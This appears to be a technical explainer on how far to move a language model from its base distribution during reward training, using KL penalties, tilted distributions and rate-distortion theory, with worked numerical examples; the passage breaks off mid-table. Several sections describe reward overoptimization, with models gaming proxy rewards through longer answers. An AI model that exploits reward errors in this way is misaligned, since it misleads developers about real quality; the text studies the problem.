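# Choosing how far to push a language model from its base distribution: the rate-distortion view

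## Background: rewards, base models and the distance between them

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text, and post-training turns it into a usable model that answers questions and keeps to a certain manner. Much of post-training relies on a reward, a number that scores each response, and on an optimiser that makes high-scoring responses more probable. The further the optimiser moves the model from its starting point, the higher the score can go. But the score is nearly always an imperfect measure of what the developers want, and a model that has moved a long way tends to give less varied responses and to get high scores by exploiting errors in the reward. So developers limit how far the model can move, and they have to choose that limit. Information theory and statistical physics give exact results about the trade-off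 between reward and distance for an ideal optimiser, but it is harder to say whether those results help set the limit for a real model.

### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y, written π(y | x). A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Such small numbers are one reason to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

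The base model, π0, is this distribution before reward training starts. Many practitioners use "base" only for a model fresh from pretraining, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model that has also learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, which is the usual starting point in practice. The theory needs only a fixed distribution to measure distance from.

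### Where the reward comes from and how developers use it

A program can check the answer for some tasks, but nobody can write one that scores tact or helpfulness, so developers learn the score from people's choices. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y), learns to predict such choices.

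The standard method, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, uses a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

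Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training fits the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability above, averaged over all the pairs, with the annotator's choice as response 1. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 7 therefore means little by itself, and the useful quantity is how far the average reward has risen above the base model's.

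There are two common ways to use the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the optimiser repeatedly samples responses from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring ones more probable. Best-of-N draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the weights. The selected responses still have their own distribution, and Lambert points out that one can measure its distance from another model just as one would after training.

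### KL divergence and entropy, by hand

The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the base model's. Then average over the trained model's own responses:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π0(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

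Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can be frozen, and only three responses are possible. Response A is "Yes." Response B adds a line on cooling the rice quickly and using it within a month. Response C spreads the same advice over four paragraphs of preamble and caveats. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

Suppose training changes the probabilities to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Response B's probability has not changed, so its log-ratio is zero. Response A contributes 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.173, and C contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.347. The sum is 0.173 nats. Single terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If further training makes the model always give C, the divergence is ln(1/0.25), or 1.386 nats. In general, if the base model gave a response probability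 p, a model that always gives that response has a divergence of ln(1/p) from the base model.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) × ln π(y)

The base model's entropy is 0.5 × ln 2 + 2 × 0.25 × ln 4 = 1.040 nats. A model that always gives the same response has an entropy of zero, and the maximum with three responses is ln 3, or 1.099. The table also includes best-of-2, which returns A only if both draws are A, which happens a quarter of the time, and returns C if at least one draw is C.

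| Source of responses | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from base (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.040 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 1.19 | 0.141 | 1.072 |
| Some training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.173 | 1.040 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.386 | 0 |

A model's distance from its base and the variety of its outputs are different things. Some training moves the model 0.173 nats from the base without changing its entropy, and best-of-2 raises the entropy slightly, because both take probability away from the base model's most likely output. Variety collapses only when nearly all the probability is on C.

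KL divergence isn't strictly a distance, since swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. The model that always gives C has dropped A and B, yet its divergence from the base model is finite, at 1.386 nats. If a model produced a response to which the base model gave zero probability, the divergence would be infinite. KL divergence therefore rises fairly little when a model stops giving some responses, but sharply when it gives responses that the base model almost never would. Developers can't sum over every response for a real model, so they sample from the trained model and average the log-ratios.

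### A price per nat, or a fixed budget

Developers can state the problem in two ways. In the penalty form they choose a price λ, in units of reward per nat, and look for the model with the highest value of

average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π0)

A small λ penalizes distance only lightly, so the model can move further from the base. Much of the literature writes β for λ. In the budget form, one chooses a cap K and looks for the highest average reward among all models within K nats of the base. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a fixed total budget, whereas *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses a cap that grows in proportion to the length of the response. A proportional cap lets a long answer drift further in total than a short one, so a budget in nats is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies per response or per token.

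In the rice example with λ = 1, the base model scores 0.75, the partly trained model scores 1.25 − 0.17 = 1.08, and the model that always gives C scores only 2 − 1.39 = 0.61. If λ is halved, the always-C model scores higher than the partly trained model, at 1.31 against 1.16. Similarly, a limit of 0.5 nats on the distance from the base model rules out the always-C model, while a limit of 1.4 nats allows it.

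The penalty and budget forms trace the same curve. Suppose a model maximizes reward minus λ times its distance from the base, and that this distance is K nats. Any other model within K nats has a penalty that is no larger. If it also had a higher reward, it would score higher at the same λ, which contradicts the supposition. So the original model also has the highest reward possible within a budget of K nats.

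Choosing between two models at random for each response gives a mixture that earns the average of their rewards and lies no further from the base than the average of their distances. The curve of best reward against budget, called the reward-KL frontier, therefore never bends upwards, so each point on it is reached by the best model under some penalty on distance, at least up to the budget beyond which more nats add no reward (1.386 in the example). Monteiro Paes and colleagues draw the frontier by varying λ, which is possible because the best model at each penalty has a known formula, the tilted distribution.

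λ is the slope of the frontier, or the extra reward from one more nat. A developer can fix either λ or K, the limit on nats, but doesn't know beforehand which value of the other it corresponds to. λ also depends on the scale of the reward. If every score doubles, λ has to double to keep the same optimum, while K stays the same, so a value of λ from one project may be meaningless in another.

### When the reward is wrong

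So far, the reward has represented what people want. In practice, the optimiser uses a proxy reward, which is a learned or otherwise imperfect score. The gold reward is the score that represents what people actually want. No one has a gold reward for human preferences, so experiments often use a larger reward model in its place.

Length is the classic case of a gap between the two. Annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with more thorough ones, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same association. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) traced most of the reward gained in two of their three settings to longer output.

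In a recent example, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained against a learned reward. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat answers, the average answer grew from 737 tokens to 1,993 while the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, answers roughly doubled in length, but the score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. One possible reason for the disagreement is that AlpacaEval corrects for length, a correction Lambert describes as a response to models that were winning by being wordy. Whether this model got better or worse therefore depends on which benchmark one trusts to stand in for the gold reward.

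*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the term overoptimization for the stage at which more proxy reward brings less gold reward. The paper uses answer length to explain how this can happen. If longer answers really were better throughout the reward model's training data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, because the data has no examples of lengths outside its range to correct this. Distance from the base model matters because the reward model was usually trained on responses fairly similar to the base model's, and its scores become less reliable as responses differ more from those.

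An overoptimized model may earn high proxy reward even on prompts it wasn't trained on, but the proxy measures something slightly different from the intended goal. Overfitting is a separate problem, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task.

The rice example shows the effect if users value B at 1 and get nothing from either the bare "Yes" or the four paragraphs. The average gold reward is 0.25 for the base model, 0.31 for best-of-2, 0.25 again after some training, and zero for the model that always gives C, although the proxy reward rises at every step.

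### The same question in data compression

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, is the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, such as shrinking a photograph by giving up some detail. It describes the minimum number of bits needed for each level of fidelity. These minimums form a curve, and an engineer can pick a point on it either by capping the number of bits or by penalizing each bit used.

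In reward training, the prompt takes the place of the original photograph and the response takes the place of the compressed copy. Reward corresponds to fidelity, and KL divergence to the number of bits. The correspondence is close because Shannon's rate is an average KL divergence between the distribution of copies for one particular original and the distribution of copies over all originals. In the example, a model that always chooses C has a KL divergence of 1.386 nats from the base model. This equals two bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one possibility in four. The partly trained model's divergence is a quarter of a bit. One difference is that a compression engineer may also choose the overall distribution of copies to suit the task, whereas the base model is already fixed when reward training begins.

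A developer choosing a budget needs to track three quantities. The reward gained is the rise in average reward above the base model's. The diversity lost is the fall in entropy. In the example, entropy is unchanged after some training but falls to zero by the end. The exposure to proxy error is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in gold reward. This gap is 0.5 for the partly trained model, which accounts for all of its apparent improvement, and 1.5 for the model that always gives C.

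## The exact theory: the best trade between reward and distance

An ideal optimiser could assign any probabilities to the responses to a prompt. Real networks and training methods are more limited, but the ideal case has an exact solution that no method can improve on. The derivation below treats one prompt at a time.

### The tilted distribution

Suppose π is the distribution with the highest value of average reward minus λ times KL. Move a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. To first order the objective can't change, because otherwise either this move or its reverse would improve it. Adding a little probability to response y changes the objective at the rate

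r(y) − λ ln( π(y) / π0(y) ) − λ

so this quantity must be the same for every response. Call r(y) − λ ln(π(y)/π0(y)) the constant c and solve for π(y):

π(y) = π0(y) × exp( r(y)/λ ) × exp( −c/λ )

The probabilities have to sum to one, which fixes c. Writing Z for the sum Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ), the solution is

π_λ(y) = π0(y) exp( r(y)/λ ) / Z

with c = λ ln Z. This is the tilted distribution. It multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and then rescales.

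One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/λ). Responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model, and a response that the base model never gives keeps probability zero however high its reward. In the rice example, where the answers A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, a penalty of λ = 1 changes the probabilities from 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.17, 0.22 and 0.61. The partly trained model from that example, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, is also a tilted distribution, with a penalty of λ = 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, so each point of reward doubles the odds.

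One can sample from the tilted distribution without any training. Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* describes the simplest method, in which one draws a response from the base model, accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. With λ = 1, this accepts A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always, or about two draws in five overall. When λ is small and the best response is rare, it rejects nearly every draw.

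The same note therefore suggests going in small steps: sample with a large λ, fine-tune the model on the accepted responses, and use the result as the base for the next round. The rounds' exponential factors multiply, so the reciprocals of their penalties add. Ten perfect rounds at λ = 10 end at the same distribution as one round at λ = 1. A developer who updates the base model between runs can therefore move far from the original even if every run has a strict penalty.

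### Free energy

The derivation found where the slope is zero, but it did not yet show that this point is the best one. An identity settles that, and also gives the cost of missing the optimum. Take any distribution π and write out its divergence from π_λ:

KL(π ‖ π_λ) = KL(π ‖ π0) − (average reward under π)/λ + ln Z

Multiply by λ and rearrange:

average reward − λ KL(π ‖ π0) = λ ln Z − λ KL(π ‖ π_λ)

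The left side is the free energy of π. On the right, λ ln Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The free energy is therefore at most λ ln Z, and reaches it only when π equals π_λ. In the rice example with λ = 1, λ ln Z is 1.108. The partly trained model has a free energy of 1.077, and the shortfall of 0.031 is its KL divergence from π_λ.

Real networks can't represent every distribution. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, among the distributions a network can represent, the one with the highest free energy has the smallest KL divergence from π_λ. So training with a KL penalty amounts to matching the target distribution π_λ, even if the network can't represent it exactly.

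The name comes from physics. A system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), and this distribution minimises the free energy, which is the average energy minus T times the entropy. Here, minus the reward replaces the energy, λ replaces the temperature, and the base model's probabilities weight the states. The signs are reversed because physicists minimise free energy rather than maximise it.

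### The slope of the frontier

Each value of λ gives one point on the reward-KL frontier. It is easier to follow how the point moves in terms of b = 1/λ, which is zero at the base model and grows as the penalty weakens. Two facts about Z are enough:

- The derivative of ln Z with respect to b is the average reward under π_λ. Call it R.
- The derivative of R with respect to b is the variance of the reward under π_λ. Call it V.

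Both follow from differentiating Σ π0(y) exp(b r(y)). The distance is K = bR − ln Z, so when b rises, K changes at the rate R + bV − R, which is bV. In terms of λ, K grows with 1/λ at the rate (1/λ) × V. Reward grows at the rate V, and dividing one rate by the other gives the slope of the frontier:

V / (bV) = 1/b = λ

The table follows the rice example along its frontier.

| λ | A | B | C | Average reward | K (nats) | Free energy | Variance of reward |
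|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base model) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 1.45 | 0.34 | 1.11 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 1.82 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | <0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 1.29 | 1.66 | 0.02 |

Between λ = 1 and λ = 0.5 the model gains 0.38 points of reward for 0.53 nats of distance, or 0.71 points per nat, which lies between the two penalties as it should. The last column shows why the same cut in λ can move the model by very different amounts. While the model's responses still vary in reward, lowering λ moves it a lot. Once nearly all the responses have the top reward, there is little left to gain, and K approaches its ceiling of 1.386 nats.

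Fixing a budget instead of a penalty leads to the same distributions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best model for each budget is unique and tilted. It also shows that if another model within that budget has an average reward ε below the best, its KL divergence from the best model is at most ε/λ, where λ is the slope at that budget. In the rice example, best-of-2 uses 0.141 nats and has an average reward of 1.188, about 0.014 below the frontier, and its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is only 0.009 nats. Methods that come close to the frontier at the same budget therefore produce nearly the same distribution of responses, so choosing among them matters less than choosing how far to move from the base model.

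### What λ might stand for

Economists and physicists used the tilted distribution long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) use it to describe a decision-maker who lacks the resources to search for the best action. They start from the physical result that squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box, at constant temperature, takes work proportional to ln(1/p). They then show that the cost of changing one's state of information must be a multiple of the logarithm of the probability if it depends only on the probabilities, the costs of successive changes add up, and less probable changes always cost more (or always less). A decision-maker who starts with habits π0 and incurs a cost of λ per nat for departing from them should then act according to π_λ.

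On this reading, λ ln Z is the net value of the choice, its expected reward minus the penalty for moving away from the base distribution. Ortega and Braun call it the certainty equivalent, an economist's term for the sure payment that is worth as much as a gamble. As λ increases from near zero, it falls from the highest reward available toward the average reward under the base distribution. In the table, these limits are 2 and 0.75, and the free-energy column runs between them.

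However, developers don't pay for training per nat of KL divergence. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, defend KL divergence as a stand-in for any resource, arguing that resource use must grow with the amount of information processed. This supports treating a larger divergence as using more resources, but it doesn't determine how many GPU hours a given divergence takes. The main harms of moving a language model from its base distribution are lost variety and exploited reward errors. λ can express how much a developer worries about those harms, but the theory of costly decisions doesn't supply its value.

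A Bayesian reads the same formula as an update of beliefs. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. With π0 as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the likelihood, the posterior is π_λ. Korbak, Perez and Buckley gave this reading in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), and Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), sets it out in detail. Maximising the free energy means minimising KL(π ‖ π_λ). Statisticians do the same in variational inference, where they approximate a posterior they can't compute with the closest distribution in a family they can work with. The penalty is then justified as the prior's contribution to the posterior, as well as a way to keep training stable.

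Here λ sets the strength of the evidence. Halving λ squares every likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. Bayes' rule determines λ only if the reward is already a log-likelihood. For example, if r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a user would accept y, then λ = 1 gives exactly the base model's distribution over accepted responses. Scores from a reward model generally have no such interpretation, so Bayes' rule does not determine λ for them.

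The equivalence also describes only the point where training with an explicit penalty converges, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out. Developers often limit the distance in other ways, by stopping early or restricting the size of each update, and the paper doesn't assume that the equivalence holds for those methods. A model whose training stops before convergence may not be the posterior for any λ.

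### Shannon's problem and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

In Shannon's problem a source emits x with probability p(x), and a compressor replaces it with a copy y. The rate, an average KL divergence of π(y | x) from the overall distribution of copies q(y), is also called the mutual information, I(X; Y). The rate-distortion function is its smallest value for a given average distortion. If distortion is minus the reward, the compressor's task at price λ is to maximise

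average reward − λ × I(X; Y)

and the solution has a familiar form:

π(y | x) = q(y) exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x), where q(y) = Σ p(x) π(y | x)

The overall distribution q takes the place of the base model, but q depends on the solution. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Arimoto and Blahut published separately in 1972, therefore starts from a guess at q, computes the tilted distribution for every x, averages those to get a new q, and repeats until q stops changing. In *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, Genewein and Braun (2013) derive this problem from Ortega and Braun's by asking which single starting distribution would serve best across many tasks. The best one equals the average, over those tasks, of the behaviour it leads to.

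Reward training and lossy compression therefore share the penalised objective, the exponential solution and a concave frontier with slope λ. But reward training tilts π0 only once, whereas Blahut-Arimoto also improves the distribution it tilts.

Keeping the starting point has a measurable cost. Suppose for now that one base distribution π0(y) serves all prompts. Splitting the log-ratio ln(π/π0) into ln(π/q) + ln(q/π0) and averaging gives

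average KL from π0 = I(X; Y) + KL(q ‖ π0)

The last term is the mismatch between the base model and the trained model's overall output. It is zero only when the two are equal, so q is the starting point that gives the smallest KL divergence, as *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) also notes. A model that learned to open every answer with the same greeting would have a positive KL divergence from its base, even if its answers carried no information about the prompts.

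Genewein and Braun illustrate the effect with two equally likely tasks. Each task has a specialist action that scores 1 on it and 0 on the other task. A compromise action scores 0.7 on both, and a useless action scores 0 on both. When the starting distribution is free to adapt, the best policy at λ = 0.01 picks the right specialist every time. At λ = 1 it always picks the compromise, which requires no information about the task. The best policy switches to the compromise at a λ of about 0.55.

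If the starting distribution is instead fixed so that all four actions are equally likely, with λ still at 1, the tilted policy earns a reward of only 0.61 and lies 0.0926 nats from its base on average. Of that distance, 0.0613 nats is mutual information. The other 0.0313 nats, about a third, is mismatch, which comes from correcting a poor starting point, and the policy still earns less. By the same reasoning, a base model that already imitates good answers should need fewer nats to reach a given reward.

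But a language model's base distribution depends on the prompt, which changes what the "rate" measures. A base model that answers a thousand different questions correctly has high mutual information between prompts and responses, but if reward training leaves it unchanged, its KL divergence is zero. Gottwald and Braun cover the general case, in which the starting distribution may depend on part of the input. If that distribution is otherwise optimal, the rate is the information that the action carries about the rest of the input. When the starting distribution depends on the whole prompt, the mutual-information term vanishes and all of the KL divergence is mismatch. A budget in nats therefore limits how far the reward can revise the answers that the base model would have given to that prompt, not how much of the prompt the model takes into account.

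The tilt must also exclude the prompt. Adaptive Agents warns that applying the step-by-step procedure to whole conversations biases the model, because users don't write their messages to earn a high reward. Tilting the whole string would make the model expect users to be more obliging than they are.

In information theory, the problem of mismatched codebooks resembles reward training more closely. An engineer has to use a fixed distribution Q of possible copies, whether or not it suits the source. Dembo and Kontoyiannis (2002), in *Source Coding, Large Deviations, and Approximate Pattern Matching*, show that the rate is then the smallest average KL divergence from Q that achieves the required distortion, so the rate already accounts for the mismatch. *Mismatched codebooks and the role of entropy-coding in lossy data compression* uses the same inequality that bounds the free energy by λ ln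 Z.

Their setting gives nats a concrete meaning. If the rate is R nats per symbol, a random copy of n symbols drawn from Q is good enough with probability about exp(−nR), so the engineer has to search through roughly exp(nR) copies to find one. This result assumes long strings of independent symbols and copies drawn without looking at the original. Neither assumption fits a language model, so the number of samples is only a rough guide to what a budget means.

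### Two formulas for the gain

The tilted distribution also gives the best possible gain directly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start by solving its formula for the reward:

r(y) = λ ln( π_λ(y) / π0(y) ) + λ ln Z

Averaging over the tilted model's responses gives λ KL(π_λ ‖ π0) + λ ln Z. Averaging over the base model's responses gives −λ KL(π0 ‖ π_λ) + λ ln Z. Subtracting the two removes Z:

gain = λ × [ KL(π_λ ‖ π0) + KL(π0 ‖ π_λ) ]

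The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric measure that adds the KL divergences in both directions. In the rice example with λ = 1, the two divergences are 0.338 and 0.358 nats. Their sum, 0.695 after rounding, equals the rise in average reward from 0.750 to 1.445.

This formula requires the tilted model, which nobody has before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain in terms of the base model alone. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, the factor by which tilting multiplies the probability of y. The average reward under π_λ is the base model's average of r × w, and the base model's average of w is 1, so

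gain = average of (r × w) − (average of r) × (average of w)

which is the covariance of r and w under the base model. The gain is large when the base model already produces some responses with unusually high rewards, since these get the largest weights. The identity also holds if one tilts by one reward and measures the gain in another, as one must when the optimised reward is only a proxy.

A developer can estimate both the gain and K for any λ without training anything, by drawing n responses from the base model, scoring them and weighting them by exp(r/λ). Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that the estimates converge more slowly for small λ. The sample size also limits how much of the frontier can be estimated, because the estimate of K is the KL divergence between the weighted sample and the unweighted one, which can't exceed ln n. That limit is 6.9 nats for a thousand responses and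 9.2 for ten thousand. The responses that a strong optimiser would find may be too rare to appear in the sample.

### The Gaussian case and the square root

Earlier work found that reward grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their Jeffreys formula "disproves" this scaling. We can test this on a case with an exact solution.

Suppose the rewards of the base model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Tilting multiplies the density at reward r by exp(r/λ). The exponent becomes

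−(r − m)²/(2σ²) + r/λ

and completing the square turns this into another normal curve, with the same standard deviation and its mean at m + σ²/λ. So the gain is σ²/λ. For the distance, ln Z = m/λ + σ²/(2λ²), and since K = R/λ − ln Z,

K = σ²/λ² − σ²/(2λ²) = σ²/(2λ²)

Solving for λ and substituting into the gain gives

gain = σ √(2K)

The frontier is exactly a square-root curve. The Jeffreys formula gives the same curve. Two normal distributions with equal spread have the same KL divergence in both directions, so the Jeffreys divergence is 2K, or σ²/λ², and multiplying it by λ gives the same gain, σ²/λ.

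| λ (with σ = 1) | Gain | K (nats) | λ × Jeffreys divergence | σ√(2K) | Share of base responses at or above the new average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.003% |

Halving λ doubles the gain and quadruples the distance. At a distance of 8 nats, the average response is one that the base model would match or beat about once in 30,000 attempts.

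So the formula doesn't disprove square-root scaling. It contains λ, which changes with the budget K, so how the gain grows with K depends on how the rewards are distributed. For normally distributed rewards, λ falls as 1/√K while the Jeffreys divergence rises in proportion to K, so their product grows as √K. The gain for these rewards reaches the square-root upper bound at every budget, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it as a bound that no model can reach.

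The square-root formula also holds approximately for other rewards, provided the model stays close to its base. Near b = 0, the variance V is still about σ², the base model's own variance. The gain is then about bσ² and K is about b²σ²/2, so the gain is about σ√(2K), as before. In the rice example, σ is 0.829. At λ = 2, the formula predicts a gain of 0.355, and the true gain is 0.363. At λ = 0.25, it predicts 1.33 against a true 1.23, and past 1.386 nats the true gain stays at 1.25 while the formula's prediction keeps rising. The 2026 result refutes the claim that one square-root curve gives the exact frontier for every reward and every budget. How far a square root still bounds the gain for general rewards is a separate question that depends on how often the base model produces very high scores.

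The Gaussian formulas also show that the effect of λ depends strongly on the scale of the reward. K equals (σ/λ)²/2 and the gain in standard deviations is σ/λ, so both depend only on the ratio of σ to λ. With a penalty of 0.5, K is 2 nats if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and 18 nats if they have a standard deviation of 3.

Values of λ aren't fully comparable between projects, even when rewards are on the same scale. Dymetman considers a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To reach 90% correct answers, an ideal optimiser needs λ = 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and ends up 1.76 nats from it. If the base model is right half the time, the optimiser needs λ = 0.45 and the distance is 0.37 nats. He proposes choosing the target success rate first and calculating λ from it, which requires only an estimate of the base model's success rate.

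Prompts within one project differ in the same way. With a single λ, in the Gaussian case, the model moves nine times as far from the base on a prompt whose rewards have three times the standard deviation. A single λ is optimal when the budget limits the average distance over all prompts, because the next nat then adds the same reward on every prompt. Yang and colleagues instead analyse the optimum under a separate cap for each prompt, which keeps the model from drifting far on any one prompt but gives each prompt its own λ. The choice matters if the widest spread in rewards comes from errors in the reward model, because a single λ then moves the model furthest on the prompts where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

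## How the best possible gain grows with the budget

Reward training changes how often a model gives each response, so it can raise the average reward only a little when the base model's responses are all about equally good. It can raise the average far more when a base model with the same average reward usually writes poor answers and occasionally an excellent one. The gain and the distance K both follow from Z, the base model's average of exp(r/λ), so the frontier depends only on how rewards are distributed among the base model's responses. Close to the base model, the variance of those rewards determines the gain, but at larger budgets the gain depends more on the upper tail, that is, on how quickly high rewards become rare.

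### A ceiling for every optimiser

No model has a free energy above λ ln Z. Write m for the base model's average reward, b for 1/λ, and ψ(b) for the logarithm of the base model's average of exp(b(r − m)). Subtracting m from both sides and rearranging gives

gain ≤ ( K + ψ(b) ) / b

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It holds for every model within K nats of the base and for every positive b, so one can pick whichever b gives the lowest limit.

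For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, ψ(b) is exactly b²σ²/2. Statisticians call a reward sub-Gaussian if ψ(b) never exceeds b²σ²/2 for some σ, which means roughly that very high scores are no more common than under a normal curve of that width. Then

gain ≤ K/b + bσ²/2

The right side is smallest at b = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and their sum is

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

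*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this ceiling for reward training and best-of-N. Mroueh and Nitsure (2025) is a later version with the same title. Normally distributed rewards reach the ceiling at every budget, as the exact solution for that case showed.

The σ in the ceiling can be larger than the ordinary standard deviation. If all rewards lie in an interval of width w, then σ = w/2 always gives a valid ceiling. In the rice example, the rewards run from 0 to 2, so σ = 1 and the ceiling at λ = 2 is 0.428. The true gain of 0.363 is below that ceiling but slightly above the 0.355 obtained from the standard deviation. Using a measured standard deviation in the formula therefore doesn't give a guaranteed limit.

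### Heavier tails

If high scores are more common than a normal curve allows, the gain can grow faster than a square root. A reward is sub-gamma if, for some scale c and every b below 1/c,

ψ(b) ≤ b²σ² / ( 2(1 − cb) )

This condition permits tails that fall off exponentially. To find the ceiling, set u = b/(1 − cb), so that 1/b = 1/u + c. The limit on the gain becomes cK + K/u + uσ²/2, and the last two terms have the same form as before. So

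gain ≤ σ√(2K) + cK

At large budgets the linear term dominates. Suppose the base model's rewards follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, for which σ = c = 1. The best gain g then satisfies g − ln(1 + g) = K. With a budget of 2 nats, the best gain is 3.5 and the ceiling is 4, whereas the best gain for normal rewards with the same standard deviation is 2. With 8 nats, the best gain is 10.4 and the ceiling is 12, compared with a best gain of 4 for normal rewards.

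With still heavier tails, the gain has no ceiling. Suppose the chance of a score above t falls only as exp(−√t). Shifting a small fraction ε of the output onto responses that score about t uses roughly ε√t nats of KL and gains roughly εt. With KL held at 0.01 nats, the gain is about 0.01 × √t, which grows without limit as t increases. Best-of-N can't achieve this, because N draws rarely contain a response much rarer than one in N. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds best-of-N's reward by a multiple of (ln N)^(1/θ) when the tail falls as exp(−t^θ). That is √(ln N) for a normal tail, ln N for an exponential one, and (ln N)² in the example above. So with a tail this heavy, capping the number of draws limits the reward, but capping KL alone doesn't. A model with a maximum response length has a highest possible score, so its frontier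 must flatten eventually, though perhaps far beyond any budget in use.

### Why a ceiling is not a forecast

The inequality holds for every possible distribution over responses, however it was produced, so a better training algorithm can bring a model closer to the bound but not past it. Mroueh concludes that the way to raise the bound is to start from a base model whose rewards have a heavier upper tail. For instance, further imitation training on good examples changes the starting distribution and therefore the frontier.

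The actual gain may be far below the ceiling. A model can use nats of divergence on changes that don't raise the reward. Even an ideal optimiser falls short if the rewards have a thinner upper tail than the chosen σ allows. Mroueh proves a second ceiling, sometimes lower, that replaces σ with the spread of the trained model's rewards and reverses the divergence to KL(π0 ‖ π). Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that the square-root ceiling depends on an assumption about the tail. That assumption is hard to check, because a thousand sampled responses give a decent estimate of the variance but almost no information about the one-in-a-million responses that help determine ψ(b) when b is large.

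### Right-or-wrong rewards

Many tasks in mathematics and programming have a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the base model succeeds with probability p. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1/p. The log-ratio is then ln(1/p) for every correct answer, so the distance is ln(1/p) nats. The success rate is now 100%, so moving further from the base model cannot raise the reward.

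Lower success rates need fewer nats. The cheapest way to reach a success rate s is to move probability from wrong answers to correct ones without changing the proportions within either group. The distance is then

K = s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln( (1 − s)/(1 − p) )

The table shows this for p = 0.25. The last column is the square-root ceiling with σ = 1/2, because the rewards lie in an interval of width 1.

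| Success rate | Gain | K (nats) | Square-root ceiling on the gain |
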